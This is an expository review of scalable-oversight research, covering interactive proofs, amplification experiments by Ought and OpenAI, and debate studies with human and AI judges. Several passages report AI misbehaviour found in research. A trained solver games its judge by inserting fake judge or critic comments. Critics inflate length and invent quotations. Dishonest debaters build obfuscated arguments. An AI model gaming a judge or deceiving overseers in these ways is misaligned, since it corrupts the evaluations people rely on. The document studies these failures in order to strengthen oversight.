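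No such protocol can be efficient for every task. If the final answer can depend on any one of a million human judgments, a judge without an honest opponent has to check them all. Chen and colleagues consider ε-robust computations, whose output stays the same even if a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. They argue that this requirement is natural when the oracle is human judgment, because people make mistakes and an important conclusion shouldn't rest on a handful of their answers. In one of their protocols, the number of human judgments grows with 1/ε and doesn't depend on the length of the computation, but the protocol is secure only against a liar with limited computing power.

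Suppose ε is 1%. If the task is robust, a false conclusion requires more than 1% of the answers to be false, and about 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false answer. A debate with a capable, honest opponent would need one check. Without that opponent, the judge would need a few hundred checks if the task is robust, and could need a million if it isn't.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that reduces the judge's work by saving and restoring the model's state. The judge asks about one part of the computation, rewinds the model to the saved state, and asks about another. The model then has no record of its first answer, so it can't adjust the second to fit, unless it can store notes somewhere that the judge doesn't rewind. The protocol remains secure against a dishonest model with unlimited computing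 power.

They tested the method with an image classifier in place of human judgment. The classifier guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels, and the computation takes a majority vote of its guesses over many random selections of pixels. On the largest computation, which made 2²⁶ (about 67 million) calls to the classifier, the judge needed only about 80 calls and had less than a one in a trillion chance of accepting a false result. Apart from a one-time preparation step, in which the judge reads the description of the whole computation, the judge took about an eighth as long as running the computation directly. The system under examination took about 60 times as long as direct computation.

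The votes in this experiment were very robust. 80 random checks give that level of certainty only if nearly 30% of the classifier's answers would have to be wrong to produce a false result. If 1% were enough, it would take about 2,800 checks. A classifier also gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question, which people often don't.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a judge who makes mistakes while checking. Its protocol rejects a claim as soon as one check fails, so each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail. A series of small checks can still be better than one large check if each is sufficiently easier. The model of the judge accounts for effort, expertise and fatigue. In an example with assumed difficulty levels, five small random checks of a matrix multiplication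 are reliable enough, while doing the whole multiplication with the same effort is not. The paper's simulations used only language models, so they did not measure how quickly people tire or how often they make mistakes.

If a person gets each check right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a true claim passes five checks about 77% of the time and 80 checks less than 2% of the time. In a debate that ends in a single check, the honest side would win 95% of the time, as long as an honest opponent can find the error when there is one.

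## What happened when researchers tested amplification?

For amplification to work, a model must learn from answers it helped produce, with no outside source of correct answers. People must also be able to split real questions into pieces that others can handle without seeing the whole question. Researchers tested these two requirements mostly separately, the first with simple puzzles and the second with volunteers, film reviews and novels.

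### Learning from a program that splits questions

Christiano and colleagues trained a model on five kinds of puzzle. One uses a permutation, a rule that sends each number from 1 to 64 to a number in the same range, and the task is to find where a number ends up after applying the rule up to 64 times. A hand-written program stood in for H. To find where a number lands after twelve steps, the program queried the model for where it lands after six, queried it again for where that result lands after six more, and returned the second answer. The program could look up only single steps, so the model had to build everything else from its own earlier answers.

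The other puzzles were evaluating variables defined in terms of one another, adding up the values of a function, tracing a point to the label of its group, and measuring the shortest path through a network of 64 points. The model learned all five, with at most modestly more training than a model that saw the correct answers. But it was always slightly less accurate than the team it imitated. The team, in turn, was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than the model was at the level below, because the team needed several correct replies at once.

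The split for shortest paths relied on almost no insight into how to find them. The program asked the model for the first step along the path, got a second suggestion by asking again or picking a neighbouring point at random, and kept whichever was closer to the destination. This resembles the trial and error that Christiano had proposed to Dai for designing a cryptosystem, and here it worked. But a shortest path has a definite length, so the search is unlikely to settle on an answer that only looks good, which was the danger Christiano saw in such splits.

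The researchers also gave the model a range of questions that included every subquestion the program would generate. For a real task, such as comparing two transit systems, the designers would have to work out that range themselves.

### Ten minutes on a programming problem

Ought tested whether people could split complex mental tasks into subtasks that make sense on their own. It called solving tasks this way factored cognition. Someone working on one piece of a physics problem, for example, wouldn't need to know that the problem was about physics.

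*Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) describes an experiment that Ought ran from September to November 2018. In it, 103 volunteer programmers worked on 40 puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that take both insight and code. Each person spent ten minutes on a puzzle, then passed the notes and code to someone new to the puzzle. One of these programmers would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve a puzzle alone. The volunteers spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, and solved four of the 40.

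The longest chain had 41 people and almost seven hours of work, and it ended with a one-line bug still in the code. The program had grown so large that players struggled to find the bug in ten minutes. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document and having no time left after reading it. They made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

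Goldhaber later said there was little to conclude about factored cognition, since the difficulty could have come from the puzzles, the teams or the software. A relay is also a poor imitation of amplification, because each player inherited the whole problem and had to work out what to do with it, while someone answering a subquestion in amplification needs only that subquestion. A debate opponent could have pointed straight to the bug, but only after studying the program for much longer than ten minutes.

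### One step of an argument

By October 2019, Ought had switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of experts' work. More than 60 participants worked a combined total of over 150 hours a week on these experiments. A judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide which of two experts was honest about a long text. If the judge asked the experts a question, a different judge chose between their replies, and could ask further questions that were settled the same way. Ought was therefore already combining decomposition with opposing experts.

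Ought (2020) published detailed results from a related experiment on Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw only one step, either the main claim with its subclaims or a subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to hold. An argument passed only if every step passed.

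| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Judges who saw only the claim were guessing. Quotations helped, but the layer of subclaims made almost no further difference, and Ought said that the data didn't show whether the last two rows differ significantly. The figures also overstate how well the judges did, because Ought chose the threshold for accepting a claim after seeing the data, and set it separately for each row so that more than 80% of the accepted claims would be true. With another plausible threshold, the judges accepted nine of the false claims in the last row and rejected half of the true ones.

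Requiring every step to pass makes a true claim more likely to be rejected. These arguments averaged about four steps. If judges accept a sound step 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they accept only 41% of sound four-step arguments, which is close to the 10 out of 24 in the table. Some true claims also failed because experts had built weak arguments for them. By contrast, a debate that follows one branch requires only the step that the opponent attacks to pass.

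Ought's rules also limited the second expert, whose rebuttals could contain only quotations. A quotation can't show that something is missing, and in eight of the nine false claims that passed the looser bar, judges overlooked the absence of key evidence. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The review called them "kids" and "brats", but meant immature adults. The evidence was scattered across the review and didn't fit into a 200-character quotation. Ought suggested letting the second expert make claims as well as quote, which would have brought the experiment closer to debate.

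Other failures would be harder to fix in this way. In one review, the critic showed approval through a long, sympathetic description of the heroine's bad day, but no single sentence said much about the film's quality. Ought expected larger trees to handle such cases, but it had tested only very small ones. In a comment on the forum post *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Dai called the results not very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had talked about.

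### Why Ought turned to Elicit

Ought finished the experiments at the end of 2019 and went on to build Elicit, software that at first helped people make forecasts. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) presents forecasting as a way to test delegating thinking to machines. It describes factored cognition, factored evaluation and debate all as "yet unproven".

Elicit later became a research assistant. Ought's staff explained why in *AMA Ought* (2022), a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum. They had found that many forecasts were limited by the research and reasoning behind them rather than by the forecasting software. They said they were building a product because their approach depended on people who cared about good reasoning and wanted to apply it to hard problems, because a product gave them better feedback, and because they liked building things.

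The new work still centred on decomposition. For example, to find out whether a study was double-blind, the system could use a small model to check whether a particular paragraph mentions a placebo and return a confidence level and the relevant phrases. According to Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), the fundamental problem in building such systems is reducing long tasks to short, independently meaningful ones. Ought describes Elicit as based on supervising the process of reasoning instead of its outcomes, and *Ought's theory of change* connects this approach to the danger of AI systems gaming measures of success.

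None of these reasons was a judgment that amplification had failed or that debate was better. The weak results may have encouraged Ought to change direction, but that is an inference from the timing. Christiano evidently still thought Ought was worth supporting, since he gave $900,000 of the $3.8 million in donations that it announced after publishing the film-review results.

### Summarising books a piece at a time

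Meanwhile, Christiano was helping to manage a much larger test of decomposition at OpenAI, in which people supervised a language model. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to summarise novels. People took more than 12 hours on average to read one of the test books and over an hour to summarise it, which was far too slow for collecting thousands of examples.

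A program cut each book into about 200 passages of a few hundred words. The model summarised each passage, then summarised ten to thirteen of those summaries together, and continued upwards until it had a summary of the whole book. People supervised one summary at a time, either by writing it themselves or by comparing two that the model had written, and the model trained on both kinds of data. Above the bottom level, they judged each summary only against the summaries it was made from, not against the book. Each task took a person less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarise a whole book.

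For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries out of seven. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored six and more than 15% scored five, as some human-written summaries did. On average, though, the model did much worse than people, and its summaries often read like lists of events. Its summaries of whole books also scored lower than its individual summaries did when judged only against the text it was given, because errors accumulated as it summarized its own summaries.

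A model trained only on the opening passages of books, and on the first summary that combined them, did about as well as one trained on the full tree. This is an encouraging sign of generalisation, since amplification has to learn from a small sample of its questions. But the most awkward result for amplification is that further training on the full tree, including its upper levels, made the largest model noticeably worse. Wu and colleagues never found out why. The training signal may have deteriorated, since labellers agreed less when the summaries they were given were incoherent, but the researchers also couldn't rule out a bug or bad luck.

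Some errors came from the decomposition itself. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, and the wider chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance. The model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Anyone judging the next level up would have seen only that summary, while a debate opponent who had read the chapter could have quoted the part about dancing. A theme that builds up through many small details is harder to recover. Each detail may be too minor to appear in a chapter summary, and an opponent couldn't restore the theme by quoting one of them.

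Wu and colleagues describe their method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed decomposition. Since the program always split books the same way, they didn't test whether people or models can find good subquestions. They also left out the final distillation, which would have produced a single model that summarized a whole book directly. That model would have had to read far more text at once than theirs could, and it would have saved little computation, because most of it was used at the bottom of the tree.

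The study also offers evidence on whether people should spend their time writing examples or giving verdicts. Writing a summary of a passage took about 6.5 minutes, including reading time, while a comparison took about 1.8 minutes because people could compare several pairs after one reading. A model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 written summaries. So once a model is reasonably good, a verdict can improve it more than another example would, even though the verdict carries less information. This is promising for debate, which trains on verdicts, but amplification can evidently use them too, and judging a long argument is harder than choosing between two short summaries.

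### Better answers or better oversight?

Splitting a task can improve a model's answers without helping anyone supervise it. EleutherAI, an open research group, gave GPT-3 nested arithmetic expressions. When GPT-3 had to give the result directly, it was right 15% of the time with one level of nesting and 1.6% of the time with three. When it worked through the expressions in several steps, it was right 66% and 17% of the time. Accuracy still fell steeply with depth because, as in Ought's trees, one wrong step can spoil the result. A calculator can check these answers, so the experiment tested GPT-3's performance, not whether splitting a task helps people supervise a model.

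An experiment tests oversight only if the overseer can't look up or recognise the right answer and has to use the pieces to tell good work from bad. Ought's film-review experiment met this condition with people in every role. The book study met it in training, because labellers supervised summaries of books they hadn't read. A separate group who had read the books then checked the results. A language model that hands parts of a task to copies of itself may look just like amplification. But if its developers grade only the final answer against a known solution, its success shows that the model can coordinate its copies, but not whether a person could trust them on a question without a known solution.

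### Thirty people or three

Barnes, who ran debates between people, gave Filan a practical reason for studying debate. Acting out HCH on a tree of 30 questions would take 30 different people, because nobody is supposed to have the whole context and a person can't forget one question before answering the next. A debate about the same tree needs two debaters and a judge. Barnes called the HCH experiment possible but "a lot more logistically difficult", and said that debate was also easier to think about because it follows a single path.

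Ought's data give some idea of the difference. Its arguments with subclaims had only about four steps each, but Ought collected nearly 32 judgments per argument because judges disagreed so much that each step needed several. If one judge's opinion is unreliable, a careful experimenter using debate would also have to repeat the debate or recruit more judges, but only for one step instead of four.

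This difficulty mattered because, at the time, experiments with people were the only realistic way to study either method on hard questions. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) proposed having people play the parts of AI systems, so that research wouldn't have to wait for better machine learning. It named amplification and recursive reward modelling (in which AI assistants help people evaluate more capable systems) as alternatives, but discussed only debate in detail. The stated reason for picking one was "depth over breadth", which doesn't imply that debate was better.

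Barnes's argument doesn't carry over to AI systems. The difficulty of rehearsing amplification with people disappears once models take over most of the roles, because thirty copies of a model are easy to run and each can start without knowing what the others have seen. Even a 30-question rehearsal would be far smaller than the trees that amplification is meant to approximate, so a failure at that size might just mean that the tree was too small.

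Ease of study still has some value, because researchers who can easily run many trials will find the faults in a set of rules sooner and can then change the rules and try again. But the two kinds of trial test different things. When people act out amplification, nobody has the full context, so any failure of decomposition shows up at once, as it did in the relay. When two experts debate, each already has the whole argument in mind, so the trial mostly tests whether a judge can follow them. It doesn't test whether a model could keep such an argument coherent. None of the experiments described here ran both methods on the same questions, so although debate was easier to study, the record up to 2021 can't show that it was better.

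## What have experiments with debate shown?

Most experiments with debate measure whether a judge who knows less or is less capable than the debaters picks the right answer more often after hearing them argue. In some studies, the debaters have read a story that the judge hasn't. In others, the judge is a weaker AI model that sees the same problem as the debaters. The experimenters choose questions with known answers, and usually one debater argues for the right answer and the other for a wrong one.

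Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer unopposed. Experimenters often assign the consultant's answer at random, so a judge who always trusts the consultant will be right only half the time, however capable the consultant is. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for, so such a judge will be right as often as the consultant is. Some experimenters also test judges without any help, or show them an answer with no argument for it. Debate can do better than one of these baselines and worse than another, which explains some of the apparent contradictions between studies.

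### Debates about hidden evidence

The first experiment used images because language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, according to Quanta Magazine. Irving and colleagues showed two programs a picture of a handwritten digit. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, by taking turns revealing single pixels to the judge, an image classifier. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% when the debaters chose the six. However, the lying program could only choose which real pixels to reveal, while a debater using language can also invent evidence.

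The first experiments with language found no benefit. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people write arguments about questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset of long texts, for judges who hadn't read the texts in full. Neither one round of arguments nor two made the judges significantly more accurate. The following year, Julian Michael and colleagues used questions from the same dataset but ran longer debates, in which debaters could quote from a story the judge couldn't see. These judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% under consultancy. The debaters in this comparison were people, and GPT-4 was not yet good enough at debating to give the same benefit.

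In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that making AI debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. They increased persuasiveness partly by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the best. People spent over a thousand hours judging for the study.

| Experiment | Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
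|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 2018 | Image classifier | 59.4% | – | 88.9% |
| Hidden stories, 2023 | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Hidden stories, 2024 | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Hidden stories, 2024 | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In every row of this table, the debaters had evidence that the judge lacked, so the judge may have gained as much from the quotations or pixels as from the arguments. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate beat consultancy on every task when they assigned the consultant's side at random. Whether it also beat having the judge answer alone depended on the task. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate gave little benefit.

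Consultancy can also be too easy to beat. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Julian Michael noted that an AI judge in an earlier study had believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If it did so whichever side the consultant took, it would have been right half the time, no better than chance. Samuel Arnesen, Michael and a colleague therefore trained a better-calibrated judge for *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They also trained a Llama model to debate against itself, as Anthropic (2023) had tried with its own models. Judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. According to Michael, debate was the only method they tested that had this effect to a significant degree.

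Assigning sides to debaters also caused problems. A project at New York University recruited people who couldn't program to judge debates about what a piece of code would output. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* explains that the team dropped the project after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were so bad at arguing for wrong answers to easy questions. Developers had trained both models to be helpful and truthful, so a judge who does well against them may do worse against a skilled model that is trying to deceive.

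### Coding and puzzles

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a dilemma in choosing tasks for these experiments. If a task is too simple, ordinary human feedback works well and debate adds nothing, but if it is too complex for current models, training with debate never gets started. By 2026, researchers had models and problem sets that fell between these extremes, and they could study debates in which the judge saw the whole problem.

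In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako, of Palaestra Research, reported mostly negative results from experiments on programming tasks and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that involve working out a rule from a few coloured grids. GPT-5-nano judged debates by the stronger GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged debates by Qwen3-8B. The debaters chose their own answers, and in debates between two solutions the judge could rule that both were right or both wrong. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. Judges who saw only the proposed answers nearly always did at least as well as judges who read a debate.

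Debate hurt the judge's accuracy most when both debaters were wrong. On the programming tasks, the GPT-5 judge accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw no arguments, 39% after hearing two consultants and 90% after a debate between two proposers. When neither solution worked, the judge was right 62% of the time with consultants and 11% with debaters. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right. Debate changed 21% of the verdicts the judge had given on the answers alone, and 76% of these changes were for the worse.

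Earlier experiments couldn't have found this problem, because one of their debaters always had the right answer. In training, nobody would know whether either debater was right, and two copies of a model could easily both fail at a hard question.

Three months later, the same two researchers, Elasky and Nakasako, got better results with Naman Goyal in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). One copy of a model proposed a solution, and a second copy acted as critic and could agree or disagree. They compared this setup with open consultancy on 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. In June they added competition mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an update on the forum LessWrong.

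The judges' scores are macro-F1 scores, which give equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. If a model is right 60.8% of the time, a judge who approved all its answers would be 60.8% accurate but score only 37.8 out of 100. The table also includes judges who saw the proposed answer without any speeches.

| Task | Debater and judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate |
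|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
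| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

Debate was significantly better than consultancy for five of the eight combinations: the largest Qwen pair on puzzles, code and maths, and gpt-oss on puzzles and maths. These gains ranged from 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points in plain accuracy. Their size also depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the largest Qwen pair's gain on code fell from 14 to about 7 points of macro-F1.

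The results are less consistent when debate is compared with showing the judge only the answer. On maths, the gpt-oss judge scored 74.6 after a debate, 75.0 without any speeches, and 68.2 after consultancy. So the critic helped the judge resist a one-sided argument, but the judge did about as well with no argument at all. But on puzzles, and on code with the largest Qwen pair, debate beat the answer alone by 15 to 19 points, which is strong evidence that the critic gave the judge useful information.

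Elasky and colleagues found that, of their five original pairings, the successful ones were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. When gpt-oss-20B judged code without a critic, it did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts they reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31%. It summarised the critic's objection as testimony. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because there were only five pairings and all the successful ones used stronger models.

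Even the successful judges may have been deferring to the critic. On the programming problems, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because critics make more mistakes on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of debate's benefit came from the judge accepting a better-informed critic's claims without checking them, even though they had told the judge to verify everything for itself.

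When debate helped, it was mostly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings of the May study, the share of wrong solutions they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many correct ones as before. This kind of improvement is more useful for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat the mistake.

Stronger models, as well as the new format, probably explain the change between February and May. Debates with a single proposer also lost to consultancy in five of eight conditions in February, so the format can't fully explain the change. Qwen3-4B served as a judge in both studies and didn't benefit significantly from debate in either. The researchers also dropped debates between two proposers because neither debater has a reason to engage with the other if the judge rates each solution separately.

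In a comment on the June update, a reader objected that a critic who may agree with the proposer is just part of an elaborate grading system. The researchers accepted that their debates were not adversarial. They had chosen not to force anyone to defend an answer so that the comparison with open consultancy would be fair. But this means the experiment doesn't test the central part of Irving's argument for debate, an opponent who is rewarded for finding fault.

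### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked whether debate can correct a judge's mistaken beliefs. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic passenger aircraft. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed is likely to accept the false claim that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. In fact, the policy restricted an existing market. About half the judges in each condition started with a false general belief of this kind.

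Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each. In all, 507 people took part in five experiments, which covered consultancy, debate, debate followed by a question on a related subject, and two kinds of group discussion. Judges chose a statement before and after each exchange. In the basic debate experiment, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. Under consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

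This result is encouraging but statistically weak. The debate experiment had 92 judges and the consultancy experiment had 80. Accuracy in the debate group started below 50%, so it would have risen to about 50% if judges had simply lost faith in their old answers and guessed. Their final accuracy of 57.6% is only 1.5 standard errors above guessing. It is also about nine points above the final accuracy for consultancy, but that gap is only 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance. When the second question was on a related subject, accuracy after the debate was 58.4%, again not significantly better than guessing.

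Other results from the study also suggest that people learn something from debate. Among people who later discussed the debate in groups, accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after reading it, although this gain wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests. Across these participants and the first group, judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' answers in a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Discussing the debate did not improve the judges' accuracy.

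Results with AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The models' initial scores were high, probably because the facts were in their training data, so Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold the false general beliefs. Debate then raised the accuracy of misinformed Gemini 2.5 Pro judges from 4% to 20%, but lowered that of misinformed Claude Sonnet 4 judges from 13% to 8%. These figures are hard to interpret because a model told both to adopt a belief and to revise it for good reasons may just be following one instruction over the other.

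Carro and colleagues tested only one AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, with both debate and consultancy, and it did no better with debate. This conflicts with Khan and colleagues' result, in which AI judges did much better with debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, such as quotations from a story the judge can't see. Claude Sonnet 4 probably knew most of the facts already, or had instructions to believe otherwise. The explanation also fits their human judges, who knew little about the topics. It fits the May results too, because a critic that classifies answers no better than the judge can give the judge little new information.

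The statements in this study are simple in structure, and no outside expert verified them. Judges only had to decide which of two accounts of the facts was more believable, without following a long chain of reasoning. The study is a better test of whether debate makes people's beliefs more accurate than of whether people can supervise work that is too complex for them.

### Training against a judge

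Nearly all of these studies used debaters that hadn't been trained to debate, although Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a training method. Over thousands of rounds of training, a model can learn which wrong answers the judge tends to approve and produce more of them, a form of reward hacking that doesn't show up in a single debate.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment with debate training on competition mathematics. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using verdicts from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the reward. In the baseline, the judge saw only a solution. In the debate version, a copy of the model also criticised the solution, and eight samples of the judge's verdict determined how the solver and critic split the reward. The researchers knew the correct answers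 but used them only to measure progress.

In the baseline, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or the critic. Nearly a third of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its solutions. Meanwhile, the judge's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline's peak and that result.

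The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. On a task where nobody has the correct answers, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they can't tell when to stop training. They don't need to know this if accuracy stays near its peak.

But the critic could cheat as well. In early runs with no limit on length, it wrote longer and longer critiques, which impressed the judge, and it soon won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques over a set length of at most 150 words. They think a debater will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it. But the limit also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error in detail. When they weakened the judge by making it answer briefly without reasoning first, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution and easily swayed the judge.

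In some runs, the critic was told to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions. It conceded often at first, but by the end of training it rarely did, and it behaved the same as critics with an openly adversarial prompt. The reward had overridden the instruction, and it did so in a helpful direction too, since solvers told to give wrong answers learned to ignore that instruction and solve the problems. It is unknown how far these results extend beyond mathematics, and the main comparison used only three baseline runs and four debate runs.

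It is less clear whether the critic needs training too. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic gave similar or worse results than no critic, and concluded that training both sides together was essential. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got a different result in 2026 using an approximation of training that takes less compute. It sampled 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selected the ones that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting the strongest critique instead of using a typical one made no measurable difference.

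These findings may be compatible. A fixed critic could be good enough for a short period of optimisation but fail later, once the solver has learned what the critic misses. Arcadia Alignment's main experiments covered only 28 questions, with the debaters' replies costing about $500 per question, and its method was too noisy to detect a small effect. But Irving's hope that self-play would keep making both debaters stronger has only modest support so far. In the DeepMind experiment, both sides seem to have stopped improving about 40% of the way through training.

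### Debates that end after a few turns

The theory behind debate relies on following a dispute deep into an argument tree. Irving told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2026 that when current models argue back and forth, they "can't get beyond a couple of turns". He attributed this to a "decay in accuracy", in which the models manage a few steps before the argument breaks down. People can debate for hours, but in OpenAI's human debates about physics, some arguments were so tangled that neither side could find the flaw.

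The experiments mostly support his view. In the May study, for the pairings where debate helped, judges who read only the solution and the critic's opening reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time as judges who read the whole debate. Rebuttals therefore made the debates longer without changing much. In Arcadia Alignment's tests, a rebuttal improved accuracy on code and puzzles but reduced it on formal mathematical proofs.

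An extra turn helped most clearly when Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge. Letting the solver answer the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level of a debate in front of the normal judge. But the higher accuracy didn't mean the arguments were better, since both sides also resorted to bold type and capital letters, and the solver made accusations against the critic.

These debates tested whether a critic's objection helps, which is one step of the process that Irving and Christiano described. None of them followed a dispute down through several levels of subclaims. Irving took the short debates as a sign that experiments can't yet show how a superhuman model would behave. By the same reasoning, the successes with a single critique are little evidence that a long debate would work down through the subclaims to the right fact.

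### No direct comparison with amplification

No known study has run debate and iterated amplification on the same tasks. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) says that earlier debate experiments generally measured judge accuracy relative to consultancy. Consultancy involves no decomposition, so when debate beats it, the result shows that two-sided argument is better than one-sided argument, not that debate is better than amplification.

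Researchers have tested debate more than iterated amplification. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling among the methods proposed "but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks". OpenAI's work on summarizing books, which used a fixed decomposition, is arguably an exception. Some of the results for debate were negative, and amplification might have produced just as many if researchers had looked for them.

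Kenton and colleagues tried a technique that somewhat resembles decomposition. The solver set out its solution in short, numbered steps so that the judge could check each one. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then dropped faster, which suggests that splitting up an answer doesn't stop a model from exploiting the judge. The result is weak evidence about amplification, though, because a single model with a stake in the verdict wrote every step.

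The May study might even support amplification. Its critic was an independent copy of the model that judged whether a solution was right, with no reward for objecting. A person using amplification could get the same help by asking a copy, "Is there a mistake in this solution?" The result supports getting a second opinion, which both methods allow. The DeepMind study is better evidence for debate specifically, because its critic was rewarded for winning, and fixed critics didn't help.

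A first direct comparison could use the models and puzzles from the May study without training anything. In one condition, Gemini 3 Flash would judge a debate between two copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash would ask separate copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro what rule fits the first grid, whether that rule fits the next, and what the rule gives for the final one, then combine their answers. Both conditions would need the same number of calls to the stronger model. The experimenters would count how often each method produced the right grid and how often the weaker model accepted a wrong one.

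## Do obfuscated arguments undo debate's advantage?

The case for debate relies on an opponent who can point to the false part of an argument. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people at OpenAI and fixed one weakness in the rules after another until they reached one they couldn't fix. A dishonest debater could build an argument whose mistake neither side could find.

### Debates about icebergs

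*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people who knew physics argued in front of judges who didn't. One problem was to work out what happens to the water level when floating icebergs containing different things melt. The first judges, recruited online, were often inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the team began requiring judges to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work. Debaters played to win, and when a dishonest one found a trick, the team changed the rules.

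In free-form debates, liars could dodge an objection or pretend it was about something else. The team responded by making debaters state separate claims and object to specific ones. One disputed claim then went forward to the next round. A liar could still make several true claims that together suggested something false, which left the opponent no single claim to attack. So the team also let debaters dispute which answer was better, given everything said in that round.

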